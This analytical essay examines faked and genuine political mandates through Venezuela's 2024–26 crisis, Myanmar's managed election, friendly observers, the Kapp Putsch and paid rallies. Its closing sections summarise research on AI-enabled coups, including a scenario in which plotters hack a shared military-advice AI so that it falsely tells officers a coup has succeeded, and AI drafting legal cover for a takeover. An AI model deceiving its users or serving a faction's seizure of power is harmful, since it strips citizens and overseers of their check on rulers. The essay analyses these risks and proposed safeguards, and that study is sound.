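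Trump's stated reason was that Machado "doesn't have the support within, or the respect within, the country," which sounds like a judgement about public opinion. In a poll published that month, though, more than half of Venezuelans wanted Machado to lead, compared with about 14% for Rodríguez, according to Axios' *Why Trump hasn't backed Machado to lead Venezuela*. Polls in a country with an active secret police deserve some caution, but fear would probably have hidden support for Machado more than support for Rodríguez.

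The officials Axios spoke to gave a more convincing reason. Machado was popular with the public but had many enemies in the upper ranks of the army and the government, and no security forces of her own. If the United States installed her, it might have to keep her in power by force. Officials thought Rodríguez could reform the oil industry and comply with Trump's wishes without alienating the army or the armed gangs. Fortune (2026) reports that American advisers also believed she would support future US energy investment.

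This is close to the calculation in Malis and Smith's model. Rodríguez offered a larger *h*, because she had run the oil sector, and a higher *p*, because the men with guns were already used to her. If "support" means support among people who could overthrow a president, Trump may even have been right that Machado lacked it, although her side had won two-thirds of the votes.

The law did not stop either government. Venezuela's constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president becomes permanently unavailable, but the Supreme Court, which Maduro loyalists controlled, ruled that his absence was temporary. A temporary absence lets a vice-president serve for 90 days, or up to 180 if parliament agrees. The court didn't mention this limit, and even the longer period would have ended in early July.

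The day after the raid, Rubio called Rodríguez's government illegitimate, but by March Washington had restored diplomatic relations with it. On 10 March the US government told a federal court in New York that she was Venezuela's "sole" head of state, as MercoPress' *U.S. formalizes before court its recognition of Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) reports. Rodríguez's team could now speak for Venezuela in American lawsuits, although it still needed US Treasury permission to take over Citgo's subsidiaries. Recognising her meant ignoring the result of the last election. The State Department justified this in a letter, reported by ArcaMax, which said that recognition would help a peaceful transition to an elected government.

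Officials recognized Rodríguez without fully trusting her, and had also drafted a corruption and money-laundering indictment that they could use to put pressure on her circle. She continued to benefit from recognition, and the US lifted sanctions on her personally on 1 April (Vaid, 2026). In a May letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), members of Congress asked Rubio and the Treasury secretary for a detailed justification. By then she had opened the oil industry to American investors, and Newsday (2026) was reporting that the administration had played down talk of elections.

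Washington even kept Machado away from her supporters. In June, after two earthquakes struck Venezuela, she boarded a private jet on the first leg of a journey home, but the US government ordered it to turn back over North Carolina, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in DW's *Trump's support for Venezuela opposition head Machado wanes* (2026). The State Department said it was worried that political disputes would complicate the relief effort. Phil Gunson of the International Crisis Group told DW that her return could have destabilised the country, and described her as a poor negotiator. A government that cared about democracy might have had honest reasons to delay her return, but it would have found it harder to explain why elections came last in its three-stage plan.

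Machado returned to Caracas in late October. By then the US supported a plan for Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). That declaration would presumably trigger the 30-day deadline that the court had avoided. On 29 October Rodríguez promised an election under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date. Diario Jornada's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones con una autoridad electoral "renovada"* (2026) reports that she described the political horizon as a sequence of goals that couldn't be measured as a calendar date.

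No election date had been set by 3 December, more than four months after the 180-day limit would have expired. According to *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (Martinez, 2026), the American plan is to change the top court and the electoral council first. The reason for this order may be sincere, since the council declared Maduro the winner in 2024 and the court upheld the result, but the order also suits anyone who is in no hurry to hold a vote.

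Machado had already shown foreign governments that her side won the vote, and she has since adapted her case to assure them that they would not lose money if she took power. On 30 November she told investors, diplomats and business leaders in Caracas that there would be elections in 2027, although she was still barred from running. She also assured them that lawful contracts would be respected, a reference to the year's oil deals, and promised the most attractive business environment in the region, according to MercoPress' *Machado unveils her government programme for Venezuela* (2026).

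### Myanmar's managed vote

Myanmar's military had a much weaker claim to a mandate but won more acceptance from some foreign governments. It had seized power in February 2021, after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won a landslide, and later dissolved that party. It then held an election in three stages between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, during a civil war. According to The Star's *'It was a fair election'* (2026), voting took place only in the urban parts of 263 of the country's 330 townships. Ethnic armies and militias opposed to the regime controlled about 38% of the country.

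The party allied with the military won easily. General Min Aung Hlaing, who had led the coup, gave up command of the army in March and became president in April. The regime did not need a sophisticated deception. It had decided who could run, and people abroad who followed the news knew it.

China congratulated Myanmar on a "smooth and orderly" election the day after the last vote, which added little to the extensive help it had already given the generals. *Pseudo-parliamentary Elections in Myanmar*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes how Beijing supplied fighter jets in 2024 and pressed two ethnic armies to agree to truces and return towns they had captured. Beijing expected a nominally civilian government to improve security and make Chinese investment easier.

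Russia and India also welcomed the plan to hold elections, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute. Both were supplying the generals with weapons, India on a smaller scale. But India did not endorse the result. It wants a quiet border and needs to protect transport projects that run through Myanmar to its north-eastern states. Asialink's *Beyond non‑recognition* expected India neither to condemn nor to endorse the vote, a position that lets it work with the generals without vouching for them.

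In January, Malaysia's foreign minister said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Myanmar's regional bloc, would not endorse Myanmar's election (Michigan Public, *ASEAN won't endorse election in military-ruled Myanmar, Malaysia says*, 2026). In May the bloc still had no consensus on recognising the result, according to VOI's *ASEAN Still Disagree to Recognize Myanmar Election Results*. Some members were less strict. Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia sent their own observers, and Thailand's foreign minister later offered to be a "bridge" between Myanmar and the bloc (bne IntelliNews, *Myanmar's fragile post-election balancing act*).

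Chatham House's *Myanmar ‘election’ shows the military regime is here to stay* (2026) concludes that China, India, Bangladesh, Laos and Thailand prefer not to see the military overthrown. The election made it easier for any neighbour that had already decided to accept military rule to say so publicly.

A foreign government could use the vote to justify a policy even before it happened. In November 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an end to temporary protection for Myanmar citizens, and cited the regime's plans for free and fair elections. Officials there presumably knew as much about those plans as any newspaper reader did. They wanted to end the programme, and the planned election gave them a justification.

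Min Aung Hlaing claimed not to care about foreign opinion. "The people's vote is the recognition we need," he said, according to Asia News Network's *Myanmar’s election ends amid mixed international response* (2026). But his government had invited foreign observers.

### Friendly observers

DVB, a Burmese news organisation, reported that regime media listed eight countries that sent observers to the first stage of Myanmar's election: Vietnam, Cambodia, Russia, China, Belarus, India, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. CFR's *Myanmar's Elections Begin* counts nine, including Japan, which wants to compete for business there. Several of these governments don't hold competitive elections, so their observers' presence was very weak evidence that Myanmar's election was competitive.

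*Zombies Ahead*, by Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather, studies low-quality election monitors, nicknamed "zombies". These groups may visit a few polling stations chosen by the host, watch for a day and praise the result. The paper links their spread to authoritarian governments and the regional organisations those governments belong to. A ruler who refused all observers would look as if he had something to hide, so he invites some who will approve.

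Observers disagreed about Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election. The main European election-monitoring mission rated the count bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where it observed counting. A joint delegation from two European parliamentary assemblies found the process around election day free, fair and transparent. The day before the vote, Azerbaijan's electoral commission had also released results through a phone app that showed the president comfortably ahead, and it attributed the release to a test. Any foreign official could learn of these problems in a few minutes, but one who wanted to buy Azerbaijani gas without facing criticism could quote the parliamentary delegation.

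Suppose honest observer missions approve 90% of clean elections and 10% of rigged ones, while friendly missions approve everything. If half of elections are clean, approval from an honest mission makes it 90% likely that the election was clean. Approval from a friendly mission leaves the probability at 50%. Someone who can't tell which kind of mission approved the election, and thinks each is equally likely, would put the probability at about 63%. Confusion between the two therefore makes friendly missions more credible and honest missions less credible.

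Foreign ministries can usually tell independent election observers from friendly ones. Newspaper readers and members of parliament often can't, and a minister who wants to deal with the new government may need to persuade them. AI could make persuading them cheaper by inventing a plausible institute with a website, a staff and a long report on the election. Still, the friendly observers in Myanmar came from real governments, and they were useful because those governments had chosen to send them.

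### Deceived, or choosing?

Foreign governments might accept a manufactured mandate because they believe it. If that were the usual reason, recognition would depend on the quality of the evidence. Governments would withdraw recognition when someone exposed the fraud, and the best-informed ones would make the fewest mistakes. Governments might instead choose the claim that suits them and cite whatever evidence is available. Their existing ties with the two sides would then predict their decisions better than the evidence would.

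Most of what happened in Venezuela and Myanmar is consistent with foreign governments choosing whom to recognise. China and Russia accepted Maduro's undocumented victory and welcomed Myanmar's election. They were on good terms with both governments, which otherwise had almost nothing in common. Washington said González had won in 2024 and had excellent evidence for it. In 2026 it recognised someone else, although no new evidence about the 2024 vote had emerged. By then, the government in Caracas was willing to sell oil to the United States.

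This explanation can be made to fit any case, because if a government rejects a friend's election, one can always find an interest in its reputation or its voters to explain why. Brazil and Colombia are a fairer test. Their governments had reasons to stay close to Maduro, and from those ties alone one would have expected them to congratulate him. They refused because he couldn't produce the detailed results. They didn't recognise González either, but the tally sheets seem to have made recognising Maduro too embarrassing.

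ASEAN's motives are harder to read because principle and self-interest both gave it reason not to accept the vote in Myanmar. Outlook India's *ASEAN Does Not Recognise Myanmar Elections Claimed By Military-Backed Party* reports that Singapore's foreign minister said Myanmar needed an end to the fighting and a dialogue open to everyone before a government with "a measure of popular support" could emerge. He may have meant it, but the bloc had also spent almost five years asking the generals for these things, and accepting the vote would have shown that they could safely ignore the bloc.

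Myanmar and Venezuela can't settle the question, particularly because the fraud in both countries was so obvious. A more convincing fake mandate might deceive someone. But Myanmar's generals and Maduro got their foreign support without one, while González couldn't take power even though he had a genuine mandate.

### What better fakes would change

If recognition depends on deceiving foreign governments, AI should help factions without public support win it more often. This should last until those governments, like the commanders, learn to discount evidence that is easy to fake and ask for stronger proof.

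That would put the prime minister at a disadvantage, because the strongest proof is still hard to forge. Maduro's government never published tally sheets that matched the total it announced in 2024, although it had every reason to and had the machines, printers and officials to produce them. The likely obstacle was that opposition witnesses held copies of the real sheets, and AI wouldn't have removed that obstacle.

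If governments mostly choose whether to accept a claimed mandate, better fakes have less effect, but they still have some. Suppose a government gains some amount from dealing with the prime minister and suffers embarrassment worth 3 if he seizes power without an election, 2 if he holds a crude managed election, and 1 if he holds a managed election that looks convincing. It accepts him if the gain is larger than the embarrassment.

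| Gain from dealing with him | Seizure of power | Crude election | Convincing election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2.5 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

China's position on Myanmar probably belongs in the top row, where the quality of the fake makes no difference. A convincing election matters only to the government in the third row, which would like to deal with the prime minister but can't quite justify it. He has to give that government's diplomats a result they can defend through a week of questions in their own parliament, even if they don't believe it themselves. If the fake is exposed, he could lose their recognition even if they had known all along.

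AI could also help governments that want to ignore a genuine mandate. Venezuelan prosecutors accused González of forgery, and a foreign minister who wanted to keep buying oil from Maduro could have said that AI had made it impossible to know whether a picture of a tally sheet was real. Brazil and Colombia would also have had an easy excuse to ignore the tally sheets. The UN experts' check of the sheets' security features partly countered that excuse, but governments that didn't want the truth could ignore it.

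In the invented country, the patron would probably first ask whether the prime minister can hold the capital. That depends on the five commanders, some of whom are waiting to see what the patron does. If the patron is willing to use a managed election as an occasion to recognise him, announcing the 70% could break the deadlock even if nobody believes the figure. But the interior minister can make the patron an offer too. His people already run most of the state, he is just as able to sign a lease for a military base, and he can promise to hold elections once the country is stable.

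## What can real supporters do that simulated ones cannot?

Suppose the interior minister stops waiting for the patron and arrests the prime minister one Saturday night. By morning his men hold the ministries, the television station and the main roads. On Monday he needs clerks to send out his orders, central bank staff to pay his police and engineers to keep the power on. If enough of them stay at home, he can't run the country.

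A real mandate binds a rival because the people behind it can refuse to work, obey or pay taxes if he ignores it. This is the best reason for thinking that nobody can fake one. An AI persona can announce that it has gone on strike, but the announcement stops no work because the persona has no job.

As a rough model, suppose the minister can survive only if at least 70% of the country's essential work gets done, so he falls once more than 30% of the people who do that work refuse. Two million invented signatures don't change how many of them refuse unless the signatures influence real people, for instance by making engineers think that everyone else has already walked out.

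### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, the German government faced a coup attempt with almost no soldiers on its side. It had ordered the Ehrhardt Brigade, a volunteer force of 5,000 to 6,000 men camped near Berlin, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, refused to give the brigade up. On the night of 12 March the brigade set out for Berlin, and its commander gave the government until seven in the morning to accept Lüttwitz's demands. Nearly all the generals the defence minister consulted declined to fight, so most of the cabinet fled.

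Brecht (1966), then an official in the Chancellery (the head of government's office), recalls that morning in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*. The government's press chief handed him a call for a general strike on the way out, to pass to the newspapers. It ended with the names of the Social Democratic ministers, all in the press chief's handwriting. Brecht remembered how bare a decree looked without an official stamp, so he put the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades asked if he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left with the stamps.

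Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, had declared himself chancellor, but he soon had trouble getting ordinary business done. The central bank refused to pay the plotters, according to GHDI, an archive of German historical documents. Kapp had asked for ten million marks, but no undersecretary would sign the request and the cashier wouldn't accept Kapp's own signature. The political scientist Stephen Zunes writes in *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) that the plotters also couldn't find secretaries to type their memos.

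The strike began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country within a day. Up to 12 million workers joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, the newspapers stopped, and army units in the city could reach one another only by courier. Kapp promised new elections and threatened strikers with the death penalty, but they stayed out. On 17 March he gave up. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as a military dictator until his own commanders deserted him.

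Brecht, himself a senior official at the time, attributes the putsch's failure equally to the strike, the loyalty of most senior officials and the shallowness of the venture. Others describe the officials less generously. *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology that follows the historian Kolb, attributes the failure mainly to the workers and to a bureaucracy that refused the plotters' orders while waiting to see what would happen. Price (1920), in *Morgan Philips Price on Workers Councils and the Kapp Putsch*, reported passive resistance among middle and lower officials, but also considerable support for Kapp in the north and east. The officials' mixed motives didn't help Kapp much, since those who were waiting to see who would win still didn't do the work he needed.

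A forger could have written the strike call, since it carried no real signatures and few readers could have reached the ministers to check. But a forged call would have cut off Berlin's water only if real workers had been at least willing to act.

Not all the strikers supported the government they rescued. Price saw a strike proclamation in Silesia that Catholics, Communists and middle-class men had signed. The unions kept the strike going until 22 March to win concessions, and forced the defence minister out. In the June election, the combined vote of the Social Democrats and their liberal partners fell to about half its 1919 level. Millions of people had shown that they wouldn't work under Kapp. A rival could learn a lot from that about the danger of seizing power, but much less about whom the strikers wanted in office.

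### Where refusal failed

Zunes compares 12 countries where people resisted a coup or where an uprising led to one. Every successful reversal involved noncooperation. Most took 3 to 16 days, although only a small minority of the population took an active part.

A few hundred people in the right jobs can do more than a million elsewhere, though the 30% threshold in the example above treats all essential workers as interchangeable. During the attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991, most Russians ignored Boris Yeltsin's call for a general strike. But strikes closed some coalfields, and technicians and reporters in the state media broadcast Yeltsin's speeches when they were supposed to be repeating the plotters' announcements. Soldiers refused orders to clear the streets around the Russian parliament.

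Resistance failed in Honduras and the Maldives. Honduran soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in June 2009, and the speaker of Congress took his place. About 100,000 people protested in the capital on 3 July, and strikes, marches and road blockades continued for months. The new government held an election under military rule that November, and the United States was prepared to recognise it. In the Maldives in 2012, security forces made the president sign a resignation letter and the vice-president succeeded him. The authorities arrested more than 2,000 protesters in a country of barely 350,000 people.

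Zunes points out that civilians fronted both takeovers and gave them legal cover. Legal cover makes it harder for an official to refuse. Brecht could tell Kapp's man that he had sworn to uphold the constitution and that Bauer was still the constitutional chancellor. Brecht observes that officials couldn't give that answer twelve years later, when the constitutional president himself appointed Papen and then Hitler.

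A faction that can't manufacture refusal may still be able to prevent it with a court ruling or a certified election result. If the interior minister has either one, the bank cashier has a valid signature in front of him. The cashier may doubt the result, but he would have to break the rules to refuse, whereas the cashier in Berlin could refuse by following them.

We can't tell from this comparison how often refusal works, because Zunes chose two cases to illustrate each of six scenarios. He also says he wants to encourage readers to prepare for resistance, and his publisher, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, specialises in the subject. Soldiers also contributed a good deal to some of the victories. In Burkina Faso in 2015, for example, loyal army units helped to arrest the plotters.

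### What crowds change after a coup

Real supporters can also influence what the winners do next. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, studied changes in political institutions worldwide from 1950 to 2019, using a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They looked at whether coup attempts came during or soon after non-violent mass campaigns for a change of regime. Adding up the estimates in their main model for non-democracies gives these predictions for the first year.

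| Events | Predicted change on the 21-point scale |
|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mass campaign | −1.0 |
| Failed coup, no mass campaign | About 0 |
| Mass campaign, no coup | +1.1 |
| Successful coup with a mass campaign | +1.7 |
| Failed coup with a mass campaign | +2.3 |

Dahl and Gleditsch attribute this to whom a ruler has to fear. A coup attempt exposes a split in the regime. If a large movement is also in the streets, troops ordered to attack it could turn against the ruler, so he has good reason to offer reforms and look for allies among the protesters. Without such a movement, the main danger comes from other members of the elite, whom he can purge or buy off.

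Portugal is the main example. The officers who overthrew its dictatorship in April 1974 had not set out to create a democracy, and some were close to the Communist Party. Huge crowds celebrated the coup, and the following year anti-communist rallies strengthened the moderate officers against their rivals.

These averages don't prove that the crowds caused the reforms, because people may be more willing to protest when a regime is already giving way. The result is also much weaker when the sample includes democracies, where a successful coup with a mass campaign has a predicted effect of only about +0.1. But the invented country isn't a democracy. If three commanders put the prime minister in power because of a forged petition, that is a successful coup without a mass campaign, the combination most closely associated with a move towards autocracy. He might keep his office and never hold the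 elections he promised.

### Crowds that someone sends

Paid or compelled supporters fall between real movements and invented ones. Unlike simulated supporters, they can fill a square. Hellmeier and Weidmann (2019), in *Pulling the Strings?*, counted 2,117 pro-government rallies in 73 autocracies between 2003 and 2015. These rallies were more common when the risk of a coup was high, when the opposition was protesting and before elections. About a third coincided with an anti-government protest in the same town.

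Governments use several methods to get people to rallies. Syria's government closed schools so that children could attend, and some people marched against Ukraine's Maidan protests for money. But few participants at Russian rallies told researchers that they had come against their will, and many spoke of civic duty, though some may have been afraid to say anything else.

Rallies are risky for the organisers too. Hellmeier and Weidmann point out that a ruler who calls for a crowd and gets a small one reveals his weakness. A large crowd may also be less persuasive once people know why it turned out. In survey experiments in Belarus and Russia, learning that employers had pressed people to attend lowered respondents' estimates of the regime's popularity.

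Whether marchers stay when the police start shooting depends on why they came. Suppose a marcher considers an injury 50 times as bad as losing a day's pay. Someone who values taking part ten times as much as a day's pay will stay until the chance of injury passes 20%. Someone who came for the day's pay, and loses it by leaving early, will leave once the chance passes 2%.

A civil servant who came to protect his job is harder to predict. If the job is worth 20 to him and he thinks there is a 90% chance that his bosses will still be in power to dismiss him, his expected loss from leaving is 18. He will stay until the risk of injury reaches 36%, longer than the sincere supporter. But if he thinks his bosses have only a 25% chance of staying in power, his expected loss falls to 5 and he will leave when the risk reaches 10%. A faction that compels people to turn out can therefore keep its crowd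 while it is winning but lose it when it most needs people in the street.

This is reasoning from incentives, and real crowds don't always behave as incentives would suggest. A government can summon supporters who are ready to face danger. In July 2016, for example, Turkish civilians went into the streets to stop a coup against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

Paying people to refuse work may also be more reliable than paying them to be brave. If the prime minister pays power-station engineers to stay at home for a week, the lights go out whether or not they care about elections. A strike has force because real people leave jobs that somebody needs done, so organised supporters can supply that force as well as sincere ones, and so can supporters persuaded by a chatbot.

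A cyberattack that shut down the power would be the nearest thing to a simulated strike. It might do as much damage as a real strike for a few days, and a faction could blame the blackout on strikers. But engineers who want to work will try to repair the system, and loyal soldiers won't start refusing orders because of a computer fault.

### If machines do the work

The argument so far assumes that rulers need people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that need. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems and robots that did those jobs could be loyal to a single person, and strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working. A ruler could eventually also replace the allies who helped him take power.

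The earlier model shows how this might happen gradually. The interior minister still needs 70% of essential work, but machines that obey him now do a share *a* of it. If a fraction *r* of the remaining human workers refuse, the share of work that gets done is

1 − (1 − *a*)*r*.

He falls if that drops below 70%, which requires *r* > 0.3/(1 − *a*).

| Essential work that loyal machines do | Share of human workers who must refuse |
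|---|---|
| 0% | More than 30% |
| 25% | More than 40% |
| 50% | More than 60% |
| 70% or more | No number is enough |

A general strike is already hard to organise when it needs a third of the workforce. When half of all work is automated, it needs almost two-thirds, so the minister becomes safe from one well before machines do everything.

In practice, some jobs have no substitute. Kapp had thousands of armed men but couldn't get a valid signature. If machines ran everything except the power grid, a few hundred engineers could still bring the minister down. But he would find it much easier to bribe or threaten them than 12 million workers.

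Plotters might not need to replace soldiers all at once either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A small force of obedient machines might be enough if the five commanders stayed in their barracks.

Refusing to pay taxes could also become less effective. Governments that rely on oil money are often less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects something similar if states can collect most of their revenue from AI companies.

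In one of its scenarios, which is especially relevant to the commanders, most officers in a country rely on the same AI system for advice, and coup plotters hack it. The system then tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The plotters don't need to fabricate public support because they have fabricated it among the people with weapons.

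When Forethought published this argument in April 2025, it said the argument depended on AI far more capable than any that existed, including robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It thought such systems might plausibly arrive within five or ten years, and it proposed safeguards such as dividing control of military AI so that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Governments can reduce this danger, but the argument is still a serious objection to the idea that every ruler will always need the public's cooperation.

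If machines replaced workers and soldiers, forged support would not replace real support, because neither would give a rival much power. Suppose six million people support the prime minister, while the interior minister has an army of loyal machines. A strike by the six million would not stop the country, and two million invented supporters couldn't stop it either. The minister would have no more reason to fear the real majority than a false one, so he would have little reason to forge a majority of his own. Przeworski conceded that votes stop indicating military strength once war becomes technical. With automation, they would also stop indicating the power to halt the country by striking.

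### What a mandate would still be worth

Real and false consent would still differ morally, because people keep their right to choose a government even if someone finds a way to run the country without them. A commander who wants to know whom he ought to obey would still have a reason to care whether the signatures were genuine, though he might no longer have any troops to command.

Legal authority could become more important if AI systems are trained to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, as Forethought recommends. A military system trained this way would behave a little like Brecht, and would have to identify the lawful chancellor. A court-confirmed election result might then decide which faction the army served, without leaving officers to use their own judgement.

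If machines obeyed the law, a forged election result would be more valuable than it is now. If the interior minister's people ran both the election commission and the court, they could give the machines legally valid orders based on false vote counts. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. It also warns that leaders could use AI to draft legal justifications for a coup. Real and fake support would therefore matter equally little only if the machines answered to a person, because machines that answered to the law would give factions a strong reason to fight over the count.

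Public opinion could also keep some influence through elites who care about it. A general with nothing to fear from voters may still dislike ruling against their wishes, or may want people to admire him. He could insist on an election his faction didn't need. But the public would then depend on his goodwill, and because he wanted to do what people asked, a convincing false poll could change his mind.
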